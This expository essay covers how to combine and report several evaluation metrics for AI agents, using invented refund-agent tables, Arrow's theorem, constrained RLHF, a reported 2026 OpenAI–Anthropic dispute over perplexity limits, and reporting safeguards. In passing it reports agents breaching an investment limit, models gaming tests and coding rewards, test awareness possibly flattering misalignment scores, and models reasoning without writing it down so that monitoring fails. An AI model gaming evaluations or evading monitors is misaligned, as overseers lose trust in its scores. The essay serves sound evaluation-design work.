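A shop that knows the success rates, rule violations and costs of several agents still has to choose one to license, so it needs a way to rank them. Any formula that merges the metrics produces a single score again. Once developers learn the formula, they can raise their agents' scores while neglecting whatever it gives little weight. On this view, reporting several metrics together only postpones the problem with a single score until someone has to choose an agent.

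The objection applies to any fixed, published formula. But formulas differ a great deal in which metrics developers can neglect to raise their score. Publishing the separate metrics alongside the combined score lets everyone see where the top-ranked agent did worse.

### The case for a single number

Economists have had the same argument about whether a firm should serve its customers, employees and neighbours as well as its owners. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, Jensen (2001) argued that nobody can maximise in more than one dimension at once, so purposeful behaviour requires a single objective. If one agent is the fastest and another the most careful, the shop can't choose which to license by trying to maximise both speed and care. Jensen's objective was the firm's total market value, and maximising it serves society best if there are no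 monopolies and firms impose no costs on outsiders. In a later version, Jensen (2002) uses long-run value to decide trade-offs between different groups' interests.

The logic is sound, but it applies to the objective, and metrics are only proxies for the objective. Managers can't observe a firm's long-run value when they make a decision, so they still need several imperfect measures of it. People who accept a single objective also disagree about what it should be. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that many shareholders care about more than money. If a firm can't fully separate the damage it does from the goods it makes, its shareholders may not want it to maximize market value, and Hart and Zingales suggest letting them vote on company policy.

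In *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), the computer scientist Andrew Ng advises teams to adopt a single metric so that they can tell quickly which of their ideas worked. If several criteria matter, he recommends turning all but one into minimum standards. Suppose three classifiers have accuracies of 90%, 92% and 95% and take 80, 95 and 1,500 milliseconds to run, respectively. Ng finds it unnatural to combine accuracy and running time in a formula. The team can instead decide that 100 milliseconds is fast enough and pick the second classifier, the most accurate one within that limit.

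Companies that test website changes on live users do something similar. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Tang and Xu, 2020) recommends one overall evaluation criterion for deciding whether a change is an improvement, and a set of guardrail metrics, such as page-loading time, that must not get noticeably worse. A badly chosen criterion can improve when the product gets worse. When a bug made the search engine Bing return very poor results, queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. How often users came back was a better criterion.

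### Four agents and five rules

An invented example shows how much a ranking or decision depends on the rule used to make it. A shop tests four refund agents and scores each one from 0 to 1 on success, procedure, efficiency and harm-free share, where higher is better. The first three are defined as before, and the harm-free share is the share of attempts without a forbidden action.

| Agent | Success | Procedure | Harm-free share | Efficiency |
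|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The shop could combine the scores in at least five ways:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Here every weight is 0.25.
- A geometric mean multiplies the scores together and takes the root, which for four scores is (s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × s₄)^(1/4).
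- A gate is a minimum standard that an agent must meet before any other score counts. Here the harm-free share must be at least 0.95, and the most successful agent that passes wins.
- A lexical order compares agents on the most important metric and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. Here the harm-free share comes first and success second.
- The Pareto frontier, in the usual sense described earlier, keeps every agent that has no clear superior across the four metrics.

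| Rule | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.808 | 0.785 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.763 | B |
| Gate, then success | fails | fails | 0.88 | 0.60 | C |
| Lexical order | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | D |
| Pareto frontier | stays | stays | stays | stays | none |

The first four rules each select a different agent from the same scores, and the frontier excludes none of the agents. Anyone who chooses the rule after seeing the scores can therefore make any of these agents the winner.

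### How developers could game each rule

A has the highest weighted sum even though it takes a forbidden action in four out of ten attempts. It scores 30 points lower than B on harm, but 18 higher on efficiency, 10 higher on success and 5 higher on procedure. The weights let speed offset harm at a fixed rate, so a developer can raise whichever score is easiest to improve and let the others fall. A small change in the weights can also reverse the result. If the shop raised the weight on harm from 25% to 27% and split the rest equally among the other metrics, B would win.

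Very low scores pull the geometric mean down more, and a zero on any metric makes the whole score zero. But doubling one score still offsets halving another, and a developer gains most per point by slightly improving the lowest score. A would overtake B if its harm-free share rose from 0.60 to 0.62. The geometric mean is also less sensitive near the top of the scale. If an agent's harm-free share falls from 0.99 to 0.90, it does harm ten times as often, but its overall score drops by only 2.4%.

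C wins under the gate because it exactly meets the standard. Exceeding the standard earns nothing, so a developer could relax a safer agent's checks until it only just passed, if that made it more successful. Manheim describes this effect in aviation. After regulators limited crews' working hours and required airlines to log them, airlines tried to keep crews as close to the limit as possible, and some crews may now be more overworked than before. Applying the gate to each attempt, as Procedure-Aware Evaluation does, at least stops good attempts from making up for bad ones.

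Under the lexical order, no gain on a later metric can make up for even a tiny loss on the first. An agent that does nothing has a harm-free share of 1 and would beat D. Exact ties are rare, so success would seldom affect the ranking. The shop could count differences of less than two percentage points as ties, but then the ranking can be circular. Suppose X, Y and Z have harm-free shares of 0.950, 0.965 and 0.980, and X is the most successful and Z the least. X ties with Y on harm and beats it on success, and Y beats Z in the same way, but Z beats X on harm.

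The Pareto frontier needs no weights, but it may rule out almost none of the shop's agents. The table shows the average number of agents on the frontier when there are 20 agents and their scores on each metric are unrelated to their scores on the others.

| Number of metrics | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on the frontier, of 20 | 3.6 | 7.3 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 19.7 |

Real metrics usually overlap, which keeps the frontier smaller. The frontier can still exclude agents that cost too much for how well they perform, as it did with the most expensive model on most of the leaderboard's benchmarks. But unless two agents tie on every existing metric, adding a metric never removes an agent from the frontier. A developer can therefore get an excluded agent onto the frontier by persuading the evaluator to add a metric on which that agent does best.

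Combining rules limits some of these tricks. The shop could require a harm-free share of at least 0.95, discard any agent that is off the frontier, and ask someone who has read the conversations to choose between C and D. That person's judgement is harder for a developer to optimise against than a formula, but it is slower and harder to explain to the losing vendor.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

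A famous result in economics seems to show that no good way of combining rankings exists. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow studied elections in which voters rank three or more candidates. Arrow proved that no rule can turn every possible set of ballots into a consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

- If every voter ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of X and Y depends only on how voters rank those two against each other.
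- No single voter decides every comparison.

The theorem applies to benchmarks if we treat the agents as candidates and each metric as a ballot. Suppose the shop gives 3 points for first place on a metric, 2 for second, 1 for third and 0 for last. A gets 8 points, D gets 6, and B and C get 5 each. If A's developer withdraws it and the shop scores the remaining three from 2 down to 0, B, C and D tie on 4 points each. D's lead over B and C depended on A's presence, which breaks the second condition. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, found a strong trade-off in existing benchmarks. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked models, the more sensitive the overall ranking was to irrelevant changes.

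But evaluators usually have scores as well as ranks, so they can see that A is 10 points ahead of B on success and 30 behind it on harm, where ranks would show only the order. A weighted sum with fixed weights and scales compares any two agents by their own scores alone, so Arrow's theorem doesn't rule it out. To set the weights, though, someone has to decide how many points of efficiency are worth one point of harm. And if evaluators rescale each metric so that the best agent in the test gets 1 and the worst gets 0, a new agent can change the other agents' scores, so the comparison between two agents can again depend on a third.

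The third condition matters less for metrics than for people. Under the lexical order, the harm-free share decides every comparison in which it doesn't tie. Giving one voter that power would be unfair to the others, but metrics have no interests to protect, and a shop may have good reasons to put harm first. Arrow's theorem is therefore a reason to distrust leaderboards that add up ranks, but a much weaker reason to avoid combining metrics at all.

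### Thresholds during training

A buyer can stop at a shortlist, but reinforcement learning generally needs one number for each attempt, so developers often use a weighted sum of rewards. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) tried holding each reward at a threshold instead. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether it had the right intent. They used a separate set of automatic measures as a proxy for human judgements of quality.

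As training pushed the rewards up, quality rose and then fell. The point at which each reward stopped being useful depended partly on how correlated the two rewards were, so a developer could not safely find those points by studying one reward at a time.

Their method changes the weight on each reward during training. In the simplest version of this technique, the weight after each round is

new weight = max(0, old weight + η × (θ − s))

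where s is the current score, θ is the threshold and η (the Greek letter eta) is a step size. Suppose a refund agent has a harm-free share of 0.80, the threshold is 0.95 and η is 1. The weight on harm rises by 0.15 in that round and by less in later rounds as the agent improves. Once the agent passes 0.95, the weight starts to fall, and training stops pushing the score much higher. In the experiment, models trained with thresholds did better on the quality measures than models trained on a fixed sum.

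Developers need evidence about true quality to find good thresholds, and that evidence is often missing. Moskovitz and colleagues also built a version that found the thresholds during a single training run, but it had to use the quality measures to do so. A threshold can also be impossible for an agent to reach honestly. In that case, the weight on that score keeps growing until it dominates training, and the target resembles the ones that led Ling and colleagues' agents to break the investment limit.

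In *The Perfect Blend*, a later test on larger models, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) used separate judges to check whether answers met set constraints while training models on several kinds of task. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to severe gaming on coding problems, which the constrained method avoided. But the judges also added new information about each answer, so the improvement may be due as much to better checks as to the constraints.

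### A dispute over one yardstick

In late 2026, two leading developers publicly disagreed about how far a single measure should determine limits on AI. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone.

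Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it has not seen before. If the text has N tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model's loss measures how well it predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Developers measure the loss after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text, and before reinforcement learning. On OpenAI's own test data, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

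Pachocki argues that this one number has tracked a wide range of abilities, including some that nobody had thought to test for, while ordinary benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The proposal also lists four weaknesses. Labs use different data, the number doesn't correspond to any useful task, it misses progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The first problem looks solvable. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft has already reported a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data. The two companies split text into tokens the same way, so their figures are directly comparable. Other labs would need a shared test set and a measure that doesn't depend on how text is split into tokens.

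Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but describes three drawbacks of using it as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the reply.

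| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method puts models and benchmarks on a common scale, so it can score a model tested on only some of the benchmarks. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate the least a model can do but not the most (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

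The second drawback is Goodhart's law in an unusual direction. Labs that use loss to guide research want it to be low, but under a limit they would want it to look high. 机器之心 reports several ways to do this without weakening the finished model, such as changing the final phase of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so raising it costs a developer almost nothing. To lower a capability score, a developer would have to sell a weaker product or misreport results, which auditors are more likely to catch. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to text that does occur.

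Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs towards smaller pretrained models with more reinforcement learning, where a flaw in one reward can teach a model to chase scores. Results from four Claude models that went through the same later training give this some support. Scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. But Fable 5.2 also scored highest on awareness of being tested, which may have improved its results, and Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. Stronger pretraining, however, makes models harder to monitor because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

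Both companies would use several metrics, and they mainly disagree about how much importance to give loss. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

A rule could set a separate threshold for each metric instead of averaging them. Suppose developers had to meet extra safety requirements if a model's loss fell below 0.89 or its capability score rose above 145. GPT-4.5 would have crossed the loss threshold and o3 the capability threshold, and a lab that wanted to avoid both would have had to disguise two different measures. An average would be easier to evade, because a high loss could offset a high capability score. However, separate thresholds cause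 more false alarms, which here could include GPT-4.5.

Larsen and colleagues think even an imperfect limit on perplexity would be worth having if a reasonable third party enforced it and people amended it over time. They are more worried that labs would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held and then use them all at once when it ended, a problem that changing the metric would not solve.

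### Choosing the flattering number

A developer with several metrics to report can choose which to advertise. A's developer can truthfully claim the highest success and efficiency, and D's can claim the best procedure and the fewest harmful attempts. Similarly, OpenAI and Google can each claim a first place on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 risk indicators from the testing company Gray Swan. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed its tests least, at a rate of 0.8%, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read, with a 2.3% chance of compromise.

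An agent can also look better on some metrics by chance. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good agents on 17 independent metrics, and each comparison has a 5% chance of wrongly putting the first agent significantly ahead. The chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. It would be lower if the metrics overlapped.

Developers can also select among versions of a model before publishing any results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, before releasing Llama 4. Developers can leave out unfavourable test results too. An index that allows missing benchmarks can adjust for their general difficulty, but it can't detect that a particular model would have done unusually badly on them.

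### Reporting rules and their costs

Evaluators can prevent much of this selection by fixing the details before they see any results. These include the metrics and their formulas, the rule for combining them, the number of attempts, the grounds for excluding a task and the number of versions each developer may enter. Fixing them in advance leaves less room to adjust the evaluation later. If an answer key turns out to be wrong, as several did in τ-bench's airline tasks, evaluators should still correct it, but they can publish the results from before and after the change.

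Evaluators should also publish every metric they planned to use, and the separate scores behind any total. Manheim points out that totals can reverse a comparison. Suppose agent X succeeds in 19 of 20 easy cases and 40 of 80 hard ones, while agent Y succeeds in 72 of 80 easy cases and 8 of 20 hard ones. X does better on both the easy cases (95% to 90%) and the hard ones (50% to 40%), but it succeeds in only 59% of cases overall, against Y's 80%, because it had more hard cases. However, each extra metric requires data and makes it harder for people to decide what to focus on, and publishing them all gives developers a complete list of numbers to train against.

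The published scores need margins of error, especially when a ranking depends on them. A leads B by 0.75 points on the weighted sum. If the shop tested each agent 100 times, chance variation in success and harm alone would give that lead a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

Luck also affects whether an agent passes a gate. An agent with a true harm-free share of 0.94 has a 44% chance of scoring at least 0.95 in 100 attempts, and a developer who enters five such versions has about a 95% chance that at least one passes. The shop could instead require 95% confidence that the true share is above 0.95. That takes at least 59 attempts even for an agent that never does anything harmful, and many more for one that occasionally does.

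Hidden checks make it harder to tune an agent to the test. They work best when the goal is clear, so a shop could publish its refund policy and announce that it tests for consent, but keep the test conversations secret. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people infer what evaluators are looking for, and suggests using secret metrics once and then replacing them. Secrecy also requires trust in the evaluators, who may have interests of their own. The shop can partly reconcile secrecy with full publication by releasing the scores immediately and the conversations after it stops using them.

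Evaluators could also choose some metrics or weights after the agents have finished. To limit favouritism, Manheim proposes restricting the choice to a list published in advance and letting an uninvolved third party make it. A lottery would remove discretion entirely. But in a weighted sum, the expected score under random weights equals the score under the average weights, so a developer who knows those averages and wants the highest expected score has the same incentives as if the weights were fixed at those averages. Drawing the test cases at random, as with the tool combinations earlier, is more useful.

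Manheim also recommends adding human judgement, setting dates to review the metrics, and sometimes using a measure only for feedback. For instance, a low score for clarity could prompt someone at the shop to read the conversations without affecting which vendor gets the contract. Keeping such a measure out of later decisions may be difficult. UK schools use a phonics check designed to identify children at risk of reading difficulties, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.
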